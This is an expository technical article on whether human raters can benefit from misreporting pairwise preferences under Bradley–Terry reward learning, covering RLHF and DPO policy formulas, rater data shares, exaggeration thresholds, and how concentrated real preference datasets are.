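# When misreporting pairwise comparisons pays off under Bradley–Terry reward learning

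## How a rater's choices become a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to what people prefer. People compare pairs of the model's responses, a statistical procedure converts their choices into scores, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers rely on comparisons because, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), people recognize acceptable behavior far better than they can formally describe it.

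Raters often disagree with one another. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two projects with trained labelers. Although the standard method treats disagreement as noise around a shared truth, some of it reflects real differences in what people want, and then the trained model is a sort of collective decision. Like a voter, a rater who cares about that decision is tempted to misreport their preference when doing so would get them a better result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two methods designed for raters with diverse preferences can be manipulated this way. Whether misreporting benefits a rater under the standard method depends on how training turns their choices into a model, and an example with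 one prompt and two responses is enough to show every step.

### From choices to a reward gap

Take the prompt "Please suggest a drink", which Xiao and colleagues use as an example. Response A recommends coffee and response B recommends tea. Suppose ten raters each compare A with B ten times, giving 100 comparisons. Five of them like coffee a good deal better and choose A 80% of the time. The other five lean slightly toward tea and choose A 40% of the time. In expectation A wins 40 comparisons from the first group and 20 from the second, so the pooled frequency, the fraction of all recorded comparisons in which A won, is $P = 0.6$. (The coffee-and-tea figures are original arithmetic; the formulas behind them are published.)

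Some interfaces ask raters how much better the winner is. Early work on Anthropic's Claude, for instance, used an eight-point scale. But according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, almost everyone reduces the answers to a chosen and a rejected response. A single comparison then carries no information about strength of preference, which can be inferred only from how often a rater makes the same choice.

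The Bradley–Terry model turns those frequencies into scores. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Each response $y$ has a reward $r_y$, and the probability that A beats B is

$$\Pr(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

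Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. A wins 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 80% when it is 1.39, and 90% when it is 2.20.

The formula can describe one person as well as a crowd. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a common interpretation of the individual case, in which a rater has a fixed utility for each response, a random disturbance from the Gumbel distribution is added to each utility, and the rater chooses the response with the larger total. The difference between two disturbances follows a logistic distribution, which yields exactly the $\sigma$ above. Here the coffee drinkers have a utility gap of $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ in favor of coffee, and the tea drinkers have a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$ in favor of tea.

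The developer sees none of these utilities. What the developer does is fit a single reward gap $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ to the pooled choices by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the loss

$$L(\Delta)=-P\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-P)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr).$$

Its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)-P$. Setting that to zero gives $\sigma(\Delta)=P$, or

$$\Delta=\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

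The estimated reward gap is the log-odds of the pooled frequency. For coffee and tea, it is $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. If A won every comparison, no finite estimate would exist, because a larger gap would always fit slightly better.

Two features of this result matter for a rater considering misreporting. First, the fitted gap depends only on $P$, not on who made which choice. Second, even if everyone is sincere, the fitted gap differs from the average of the raters' own utility gaps. The fitted gap is 0.41, while that average is $(1.39-0.41)/2=0.49$, because the procedure averages the frequencies before taking the log-odds.

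Real datasets are messier than this. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that a given response typically appears in just one comparison, so developers can't estimate a separate reward for each response and instead train a neural network to predict rewards from features of the text. With three or more responses, there may also be no set of rewards that matches all the choice frequencies. In an example from Dong and colleagues, this happens because the first response beats the second two-thirds of the time, the second beats the third equally often, and the third beats the first equally often. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects also replace the choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting a model, which erases the difference between 60% and 90% support. None of these complications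 arises with two responses and choices left as the raters made them, so that case is a good starting point.

### From the reward gap to a policy

A policy, in this literature, is the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training, and looks for a new policy $\pi$ that maximizes

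$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_y]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference policy; the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ under $\pi$, and it is zero only when the two policies coincide. The KL strength $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. (Some papers, including the survey by Halpern and colleagues, use $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity, so that a large $\beta$ there means a weak penalty.)

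The best policy has a closed form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in full:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_y/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r_{y'}/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r_y/\beta}$, then divides by the total, $Z$, so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving it for $r_y$ and substituting into the objective gives $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is optimal.

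For two responses, dividing $\pi^*(A)$ by $\pi^*(B)$ removes $Z$, and inserting the fitted reward gap gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

When $\beta=1$ and the reference policy gives both responses the same probability, the right-hand side simplifies to $P/(1-P)$, so $\pi^*(A)=P$. If 60% of the recorded choices favor coffee, the trained model recommends coffee 60% of the time. Xiao and colleagues identify this as the case in which the policy reproduces the preferences in the reward model.

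With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, a rater who moves the pooled frequency by one percentage point moves the trained model by exactly one percentage point, which makes the arithmetic of misreporting easy to follow. But Xiao and colleagues regard a uniform reference as practically impossible for a language model. When they drew random pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference policy's split between the two responses was very often close to all or nothing. If the reference policy had recommended coffee only 20% of the time, its odds of $0.25$, multiplied by the raters' odds of $1.5$, would come to $0.375$. The trained model would then recommend coffee about 27% of the time, although most of the raters' choices favored coffee. A smaller $\beta$ also magnifies whatever gap the raters produced.

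### The same policy without a reward model

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. They noticed that the formula for $\pi^*$ also runs backwards: given a policy, it determines the rewards for which that policy would be optimal, up to a constant. So one can write the reward gap in terms of the policy,

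$$v=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right],$$

and train the policy directly on the choices. Over the pooled comparisons of A with B, the DPO loss is

$$-P\log\sigma(v)-(1-P)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(v)\bigr).$$

This is the earlier loss with $v$ in place of $\Delta$, so it is minimized at the same value, $v=\log(P/(1-P))$. Solving for the policy's odds again gives the two-response formula above. A rater therefore has the same incentives under fully trained DPO as under a reward model followed by KL-penalized training.

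The argument assumes that each response has its own parameter, so that training can set $v$ to any value. Real language models have far fewer parameters than possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of a policy with three responses and one parameter, where raising the probability of the second-best response lowers that of the best. If most of the data compare the second-best response with the worst, DPO moves the parameter in the wrong direction and the policy ends up worse than it started. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also treats separate parameters as an assumption that often fails in practice.

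Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal policy gives the human-preferred response the higher probability. That condition fails in the example with the 20% reference, where the trained model still gives tea the higher probability. Yet the two methods agree there, since DPO's minimum is at $v=0.41$ and the policy again gives coffee 27%. The disagreement seems to arise because Yang and colleagues treat each pair as having one winner, in which case DPO's loss has no minimum at any finite $v$. When the records contain verdicts in both directions, the derivation holds for any reference policy that gives both responses some probability.

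### What the rater is after

Write $u_i(y)$ for rater $i$'s own utility from response $y$. The rater judges a trained model by the expected value of what it produces:

$$U_i(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,u_i(y).$$

Kleine Buening and colleagues use this definition. So, in effect, do Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, who subtract the value of choosing at random, a constant that changes no comparison between models. With two responses it simplifies to

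$$U_i(\pi)=u_i(B)+\pi(A)\,\bigl[u_i(A)-u_i(B)\bigr].$$

A rater who prefers coffee, however slightly, wants $\pi(A)$ to be as high as possible. The size of the utility gap only determines how much the rater gains from an increase, which is about 0.014 units of utility per percentage point for the coffee drinkers above.

Raters may also misreport to gain influence or payment on the platform they work for, as in the model in Hao and Duan's *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), where the platform later checks workers' answers against, for example, real traffic data. Hao and Duan point to evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, give false answers to screening questions to reach better-paid work. This shows that paid workers respond to money, but not that they misreport to change a future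 model's behavior. Lambert lists as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values. The case for worrying about self-interested reports is thus mostly structural, because wherever groups of raters differ in their preferences, pooling their answers gives each group a reason to distort its own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about Bradley–Terry reward learning and adds that DPO has the same aggregation problem.

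### Two meanings of honesty

What would count as shading one's answers? The literature has two standards, and they disagree about a very ordinary kind of behavior.

Kleine Buening and colleagues count a rater as truthful if their choices follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities for their real utilities. An honest coffee drinker from the example picks coffee with probability 0.8, which is the rater's honest frequency $q$, and picks tea about twice in ten comparisons. Hao and Duan use a similar standard. Their workers report a number between 0 and 1, and a worker who holds a belief of 0.8 but reports 1 has misreported.

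Under the other standard, an honest rater always names the response they think is better. Wojtowicz and colleagues use such reports in one of their voting schemes, where each rater casts only a directional vote on each question. They do so because a rater cannot exaggerate a vote that carries no magnitude. Under this standard, the coffee drinker who answers "coffee" ten times out of ten is honest and could lie only by saying "tea".

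Which standard is more reasonable depends on what the noise is. Sun and colleagues assume that raters make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. If the two "tea" answers are mistakes, a rater who slows down and gets all ten right is being more careful, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. If they reflect brief but real changes in taste, answering "coffee" every time hides those changes. The Bradley–Terry fit relies on the first standard. With enough choices from one noisy rater, it recovers that rater's utility gap of 1.39, but if a rater always gives the same answer, there is no finite estimate, however strong or weak the preference is.

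Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting by the probabilities behind a rater's choices, not by single labels, because a rater who changes a label after the fact might be manipulating the data or just correcting a slip. An observer also can't be sure from the labels alone whether a rater is sincere, since a sincere rater with $q=0.8$ will name coffee ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

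A rater exaggerates by always choosing the response they prefer, even though sincere, noisy answers would sometimes favor the other one. This is a misreport if honest answers are supposed to include that noise, but it is honest if raters are supposed to name the response they prefer. A rater flips a comparison by deliberately reporting that the less preferred response is better. Flipping is a misreport by either standard and, when there are only two responses, works against the rater.

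A self-interested rater misreports to get a model that is better by their own utilities. A careless rater gives wrong answers without aiming for any outcome, and a saboteur aims to damage the model rather than to get one they would like to use.

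## How a rater's share of the data moves the estimated reward

Take one pair again and separate one rater's comparisons from everybody else's. The others choose A with frequency $p$. The rater supplies a share $s$ of the comparisons on the pair and reports A with frequency $r$ (a frequency here, not a reward). The pooled frequency is then a weighted average,

$$P=(1-s)p+sr,$$

and the estimated reward gap is still $\log(P/(1-P))$. A sincere rater reports at their honest frequency, so $r=q$, while a rater who misreports picks some other $r$. (The worked figures that follow are original arithmetic; published results carry the names of their sources.)

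Suppose the others lean toward B, with $p=0.4$, and the rater sincerely leans toward A, with $r=0.7$. Without the rater, the reward gap is $\log(0.4/0.6)=-0.41$. If the rater supplies 20 of 100 comparisons, A gets 14 votes from the rater and 32 from the others, so $P=0.46$ and the gap shrinks to $-0.16$. If the rater supplies only 10, $P=0.43$ and the gap is $-0.28$. B has the higher reward in both cases. The rewards are equal only when $0.4+0.3s=0.5$, which gives $s=1/3$, or half as many comparisons from the rater as from everyone else combined.

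For any $p<1/2<r$, A overtakes B once the rater's share exceeds

$$s^*=\frac{1/2-p}{r-p}.$$

The threshold depends heavily on how divided the others are. If they chose A 49% of the time instead of 40%, a share just under 5% would be enough. (Always answering "A" would also lower it, from 1/3 to 1/6 in the original example.)

Crossing the threshold makes the rater pivotal, but how much the rater gains depends on how the developer uses the rewards. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, the trained model's probability of producing A rises in proportion to the rater's share, from 0.40 with no rater to 0.43, 0.46 and finally 0.50, with no jump at the threshold. The threshold matters much more if the developer always picks the response with the highest reward, or uses a $\beta$ so small that the policy almost always does the same.

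### An approximation for small shares

The derivative of $\log(P/(1-P))$ is $1/P+1/(1-P)$, which equals $1/(P(1-P))$. The rater moves the pooled frequency by $s(r-p)$, so for a small share the reward gap changes by about

$$\frac{s(r-p)}{p(1-p)}.$$

In the example, the approximation comes to $1.25s$. It gives a change of 0.125 at a 10% share, where the exact change is 0.124, and 0.250 at a 20% share, where the exact change is 0.245. It is inaccurate when the share is large and the pair is lopsided. With $p=0.9$, $r=0.2$ and $s=0.2$, it gives a fall of 1.56, but the exact fall is 1.04.

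The sign of the change depends on whether $r$ exceeds $p$, not on which response the rater prefers. If the others choose A 80% of the time and the rater, who also prefers A, chooses it 70% of the time, then at a 20% share the rater's sincere answers lower the estimated reward gap from 1.39 to 1.27. This rater wants more of A, so they would have done better not to take part than to answer honestly.

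That calculation compares answering with not answering. To judge a misreport, we instead compare it with the sincere answers the same rater could have given with the same share. Replacing the honest frequency $q$ with a report $r$ moves the pooled frequency by $s(r-q)$ and the gap by roughly $s(r-q)/(P(1-P))$, where $P$ is the pooled frequency under sincere answers. In both formulas, doubling the share roughly doubles the effect, as long as the effect stays small.

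### The same vote on a close pair and on a lopsided one

A vote's leverage, meaning how far changing it moves the reward gap, depends on how the other votes are split. If 100 comparisons are split 50–50 between A and B, changing one vote from B to A moves the gap from 0 to $\log(51/49)=0.04$. If they are split 90–10 in favor of A, the same change moves the gap from $\log(90/10)=2.20$ to $\log(91/9)=2.31$, an increase of about 0.12. The pooled frequency of A rises by one percentage point in both cases, but the reward gap moves about three times as far on the lopsided pair.

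The reason is the denominator $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 at an even split and 0.09 at 90–10. A general version of this rule exists for reward models of any form. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use a standard result from robust statistics: giving one training example slightly more weight moves the fitted parameters by minus the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, times the gradient of that example's own loss. With one pair there is only one parameter, the gap $\Delta$, and the formula reduces to a few lines:

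- The second derivative of the average loss at the fitted gap is $P(1-P)$.
- A vote for A has gradient $-(1-P)$, so adding one to $n$ comparisons raises the gap by about $1/(nP)$.
- A vote for B has gradient $P$, so adding one lowers the gap by about $1/(n(1-P))$.
- Changing a vote from B to A removes one and adds the other, which moves the gap by about $1/(nP(1-P))$.

The second and third lines give very different values when a pair is lopsided. With votes at 90–10, one more vote for the popular response raises the gap by 0.011, while one more for the unpopular response lowers it by 0.095. A dissenting rater therefore moves the estimate almost nine times as far as one who joins the majority. In a neural reward model, the matrix is too large to invert, so Min and colleagues approximate it. One label in such a model also moves the rewards of other responses with similar features.

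A larger change in the reward does not always produce a larger change in the model's probabilities. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, the model reproduces the pooled frequency, so changing one vote in 100 moves the probability of A by one percentage point on both the evenly split pair and the 90–10 pair. With other reference policies, the effect differs between the pairs. If the reference policy produces A 20% of the time, the changed vote adds 0.6 percentage points on the evenly split pair and 2.4 on the 90–10 pair.

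### Pairs with a single label

When one rater supplies every comparison on a pair, $s=1$ and $P=r$, whatever other people would have chosen. If there is only one comparison, $r$ is either 0 or 1. If the rater chose A, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ and the best-fitting gap is infinite, as it is for any pair that A always wins. If that gap were taken literally, one answer would be enough to stop the trained model from ever producing B again.

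Fang and colleagues give the general condition for a finite estimate, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. However the responses are divided into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one in the other. With only two responses, each must have won at least once. A single label can't meet this condition, and neither can any set of comparisons in which one response appears only once. Most responses in preference data appear only once, so a model with a separate reward for each response usually gives an infinite estimate.

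One remedy that Fang and colleagues describe is a ridge penalty, which charges the estimate for the squared size of the rewards. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$ to the loss from one vote for A and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$1-\sigma(\Delta)=\lambda\Delta.$$

The left side falls from 1/2 toward 0 as $\Delta$ grows from zero, and the right side rises without limit, so they are equal at exactly one finite gap. That gap is 0.40 for $\lambda=1$, 1.63 for $\lambda=0.1$, and 3.36 for $\lambda=0.01$. These are also the most probable values of the gap given the data, under a normal prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$.

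The penalty bounds the gap, but the rater still determines its sign. With $\lambda=0.1$, choosing B instead of A moves the gap from $+1.63$ to $-1.63$. This change of 3.27 is about 80 times the change from switching one vote on an evenly split pair with 100 labels. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, it lowers the model's probability of producing A from 84% to 16%. If a second rater disagreed with the first, the gap would return to zero.

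A rater can supply a tiny share of a dataset but all the data on a particular pair. The rater's share of the data on a pair determines how much they control that pair's reward gap. Their share of the whole dataset matters for questions that recur across many prompts, such as whether longer answers are better.

### How concentrated real datasets are

Published figures on how much of the data each rater supplies are incomplete. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how the choice of annotators affects results, notes that few preference datasets with several labels per item record who gave each label. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses votes from Arena, a platform where the public compares language models, and reports that the data don't identify voters and that one person may have voted many times. Among datasets that do include counts per rater, the raters' shares vary greatly.

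| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Average share of the dataset | Labels per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH (2022) | 115 | 169,352 | 0.87% | 1 |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 27,172 | 0.07% | 1 |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 233,319 | 0.03% | usually 1; at least 10 raters on 2,582 prompts |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | over 6,400 | 40,476 pairs | under 0.02% | 3–5 |
| 3D Arena (2025) | 8,096 | 123,243 | 0.01% | varies |
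| WorldJen (2026) | 7 | 2,696 | 14% | 3–7 |

The counts for the first three come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries in which people choose the best of four responses. The median rater made 67 comparisons, about 0.03% of the total. If a rater had the same share of the data on a question that everyone answered, and chose A 70% of the time, they could change which response had the higher reward only if the other raters' choices were within about 0.006 percentage points of an even split.

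A rater's share of the data can be large on individual prompts. Raters in Community Alignment wrote their own prompts for every turn after the first, so each rater supplied all the data on the responses to those prompts. Even on prompts with ten or more raters, one rater can supply more than a tenth of the data on a given pair. This can happen when a developer breaks each choice among four responses into pairs, because only the raters who chose A or B contribute to the comparison of A with B.

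For Anthropic HH, an early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, the average share probably understates how much the busiest raters contributed. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes around 30 "select" workers who regularly received high-priority tasks, and a second group who worked less regularly. If those 30 had supplied all the data, their average share would have been 3.3%. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) also reports that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the data in that volunteer project.

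In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), each rater supplies a very small share of the dataset but a large share of the scores on each pair they rate. Three to five people score every pair from $-3$ to $3$, with no zero. The developers keep the three scores that agree most, discard the pair if those differ by more than 2, and otherwise round their average. They don't train reward models on pairs that round to zero. Because of these rules, the share formula doesn't apply directly. When there are three scores and two raters favor A, a third who favors B can't make B the winner but always removes the pair from reward training, either because the scores differ by more than 2 or because the average rounds to zero, as with 1, 1 and $-1$. When there are four or five scores and the others agree closely, the filter drops the dissenting one.

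The last two rows of the table come from evaluations in which people compare the outputs of generative models to rank the models. *3D Arena* (2025) reports a median of 8 votes per user and treats this as evidence that "super voters" do not dominate. Only 3.7% of users, about 300 people, cast more than 50 votes. But they must have supplied at least 12% of all votes, and based on the published figures they could have supplied well over half.

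At the other extreme, three of the seven raters in *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, each judged all 750 pairs and so each supplied 27.8% of the votes in a single Bradley–Terry fit. A rater who cast that share of the votes on a pair and chose A 70% of the time could put A ahead even if the others chose it only 43% of the time. One person's sincere answers can most easily decide a result in a small expert panel.

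### What happens when a rater leaves

The direct way to measure a rater's influence is to delete their answers and fit the model again. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did this with experts on Chinese painting. Five experts compared the same 612 pairs drawn from 50 paintings, so each supplied 20% of the answers on every pair. The researchers turned the choices into rankings with Elo, a rating method closely related to Bradley–Terry. When they removed one expert, the new ranking's rank correlation with the original averaged 0.975, where 1 means an identical order. Rerunning the method with all five experts gave a correlation of 0.991, so some of the difference would have appeared without removing anyone. The top of the ranking changed more. The top-ten lists before and after the removal overlapped by 86% on average, so typically one or two of the ten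 paintings changed.

Resampling the raters is a harsher test. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) repeatedly drew a new panel from the original raters with replacement, which typically leaves out over a third of them and counts some others more than once. They then checked whether the top item matched the one in a reference ranking. With a Bradley–Terry fit that treats all raters as equally reliable, it matched every time on MT-Bench, a test of language models, but only 57% of the time on ConHa, an image compression dataset. Both reference rankings came from the full data, so the ConHa figure means that the winner depended heavily on which raters were in the panel. On a third dataset, also about image compression, the top item matched an official contest leaderboard 99% of the time with raters who had passed vision and display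 checks, and 24% of the time with the unscreened group. The 24% figure reflects both instability and disagreement between the raters and the leaderboard.

A ranking can depend on far less than one person's data. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. On Chatbot Arena (now Arena), removing two of 57,477 votes was enough. In both, the second-place model had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Removing these votes against a heavy favorite, the kind with the most leverage in the 90–10 example, moved the second-place model into first. The MT-Bench ranking was much more robust, and changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues chose the most damaging votes using the whole dataset, and an ordinary voter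 would have no way of knowing that their two votes were the ones that mattered.

A ranking can also stay the same when the labels on many individual pairs change. *Whose Gold?* examines MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons among six language models in which two crowdworkers and two experts labeled every pair. Replacing one group's labels with the other's reversed the preference on 29.8% of the items, yet the ranking of the six models stayed the same under four of the five ways of handling ties tested. Each model's position averages over thousands of comparisons, so reversals in opposite directions can cancel. A reward model has to score individual responses, often from one label each, so a rater's influence is much less likely to cancel out.

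## Always choosing the preferred response

The Bradley–Terry model treats a rater's consistency as strength of preference. A rater who picks A over B in 7 of 10 comparisons has an estimated utility gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. At 9 in 10 the estimate is 2.20, at 99 in 100 it is 4.60, and at 10 in 10 it is infinite. A rater with a mild preference for A can therefore appear to have an enormous one by always choosing A.

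Pooling limits how much this achieves, because a rater can at most turn their whole share of the comparisons into votes for A. In the earlier pair, the others choose A 40% of the time and the rater's honest frequency is 0.7. (The arithmetic on this pair is original, as are the gain formula and the proof below.) If the rater supplies 10% of the comparisons, exaggeration raises the pooled frequency from 0.43 to 0.46, and B stays ahead. If they supply 20%, it raises the frequency from 0.46 to 0.52, which moves the reward gap from $-0.16$ to $+0.08$, and A wins. On this pair, exaggerating has exactly the same effect as doubling the rater's share and answering sincerely.

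Always choosing A puts it ahead once $0.4+0.6s>0.5$, which means a share above 1/6. Sincere answers need a share above 1/3. Between those two shares, exaggeration alone decides which response has the higher reward. The general threshold for an exaggerating rater is

$$\frac{1/2-p}{1-p},$$

and $q$ doesn't appear in it. A rater who barely prefers A, with $q=0.55$, would need two-thirds of the data to put A ahead sincerely, but needs only a sixth by exaggerating, the same as everyone else who prefers A.

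This limit disappears if the developer fits a separate reward gap for each rater and then averages the gaps. Suppose ten raters compare the pair equally often, and nine of them choose A 40% of the time. If the tenth answers sincerely, the average gap is $-0.28$. If the tenth instead chooses A 99 times in 100, their gap becomes 4.60 and the average rises to $+0.09$, so a 10% share is enough to make A the winner. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a method designed to maximize raters' average welfare has a severe version of this weakness. In their example, one rater overstates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody, and the resulting policy can be almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

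Most raters see a given pair only once, so "always" usually has to mean across similar pairs. A rater who mildly prefers short answers might pick the shorter one every time, even when the longer one appealed to them more. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that neural reward models tend to give similar responses similar rewards, which also helps keep the estimated gaps finite. Because of this tendency, consistent choices across similar pairs take the place of repeated choices on one pair.

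### Who gains most

With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, the trained model produces A with probability $P$. Exaggeration raises that probability by $s(1-q)$. A rater with utility gap $u$ in favor of A has $q=\sigma(u)$, so their expected utility rises by

$$G(u)=s\,u\,\bigl(1-\sigma(u)\bigr)=\frac{s\,u}{1+e^{u}}.$$

The gain does not depend on the others' frequency $p$, so the rater gains just as much when A is already winning. The gain is small for a nearly indifferent rater, who can move the model a good deal but hardly cares about the result, and for one with a strong preference, who already chooses A almost every time. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1+e^u=ue^u$, or $e^{-u}=u-1$, so the gain is largest at $u\approx1.28$, where it equals $s\,e^{-u}\approx0.28s$.

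| Honest frequency | Utility gap | Rise in A's probability at a 10% share | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 4.5 points | 0.009 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 3.0 points | 0.025 |
| 0.78 | 1.27 | 2.2 points | 0.028 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.0 point | 0.022 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.1 points | 0.005 |

The peak is quite flat. Anyone with an honest frequency between about 0.70 and 0.86 gets at least 90% of the maximum.

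If the developer instead deploys whichever response has the higher reward, a rater gains the full $u$ from exaggerating if their share lies between the two thresholds, and nothing otherwise. The range between the thresholds is wider for raters with milder preferences. With the others at 40%, it runs from 1/6 to 2/3 for a rater with $q=0.55$, but only from 1/6 to 1/5 for one with $q=0.9$.

These calculations assume that the rater wants as much of A as possible. A more modest rater might want the model to mirror their own preferences and produce A 70% of the time. To get there they would have to report A with frequency

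$$r=\frac{0.7-0.4(1-s)}{s},$$

which is above 1 for any share below one-half. So this rater also does best by always choosing A, unless they supply at least half the data. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe the same incentive where people submit numbers and the system averages them. A user might rate a response 0 or 10 to pull the average toward their real opinion. They also cite the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast. Both examples make the incentive plausible, but neither is a measurement of what raters of language models do.

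### Why flipping never helps with two responses

Suppose a rater prefers A and supplies some positive share of the comparisons. Consider what happens as they report A more often:

1. The pooled frequency $P=(1-s)p+sr$ rises with $r$.
2. The reward gap $\log(P/(1-P))$ rises with $P$.
3. The trained model's odds of producing A are the reference odds times $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. They rise with the gap for every positive $\beta$, provided the reference policy gives both responses some probability.
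4. The rater's expected utility is $u_i(B)+\pi(A)\,u$ with $u>0$, so it rises with $\pi(A)$.

The best report is therefore $r=1$, whatever the other raters do and however strong the KL penalty is. Changing a vote from A to B lowers $r$ and makes the rater worse off. If the developer instead deploys the response with the higher reward, changing a vote either has no effect or makes B win, so the rater still can't gain.

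A rater who always names the response they think is better has $r=1$ and cannot exaggerate further. With two responses and plain votes, no rater has a reason to be dishonest if honesty means naming the response they think is better. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead define honesty as answering with Bradley–Terry noise, and under that definition every rater with a preference and a finite utility gap gains by misreporting.

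Their impossibility result has an exception that matches this case. The result uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which any voting rule that nobody can manipulate either always follows one particular voter or always chooses from one fixed pair of options. Training on two responses chooses from a fixed pair, so the theorem does not rule out that it is immune to manipulation. But the theorem concerns voters who report rankings, so it does not guarantee immunity when the honest report is a frequency, which a voter can exaggerate.

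### Whether noise reflects weak preference

So far, we have treated a rater's inconsistency as a measure of how little they care, but choices alone can't establish that. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out that choice frequencies reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the noise. Someone who picks A more than half the time might still prefer B if their swings toward B are rare but very large.

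Good evidence supports a weaker claim, that people choose more consistently when the options differ more. For choices with a right answer, such as which of two lights is brighter, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. They also cite studies that found it for favorite colors and for gambles. This evidence supports comparing one person's consistency across pairs, but not comparing two people's consistency on the same pair, which a pooled fit does in effect.

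A small test with language model responses points the same way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the comparisons they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". If we ignore ties and treat each answer as an independent draw, those rates correspond to honest frequencies of about 0.85 and 0.71, or utility gaps of 1.70 and 0.88. Bradley–Terry predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few repeats it could easily be due to chance.

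Some inconsistency seems to reflect no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where one person had given identical content scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 57% of these as "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object that the standard model treats this person just like someone who has no view, or whose answers depend on the order of the responses.

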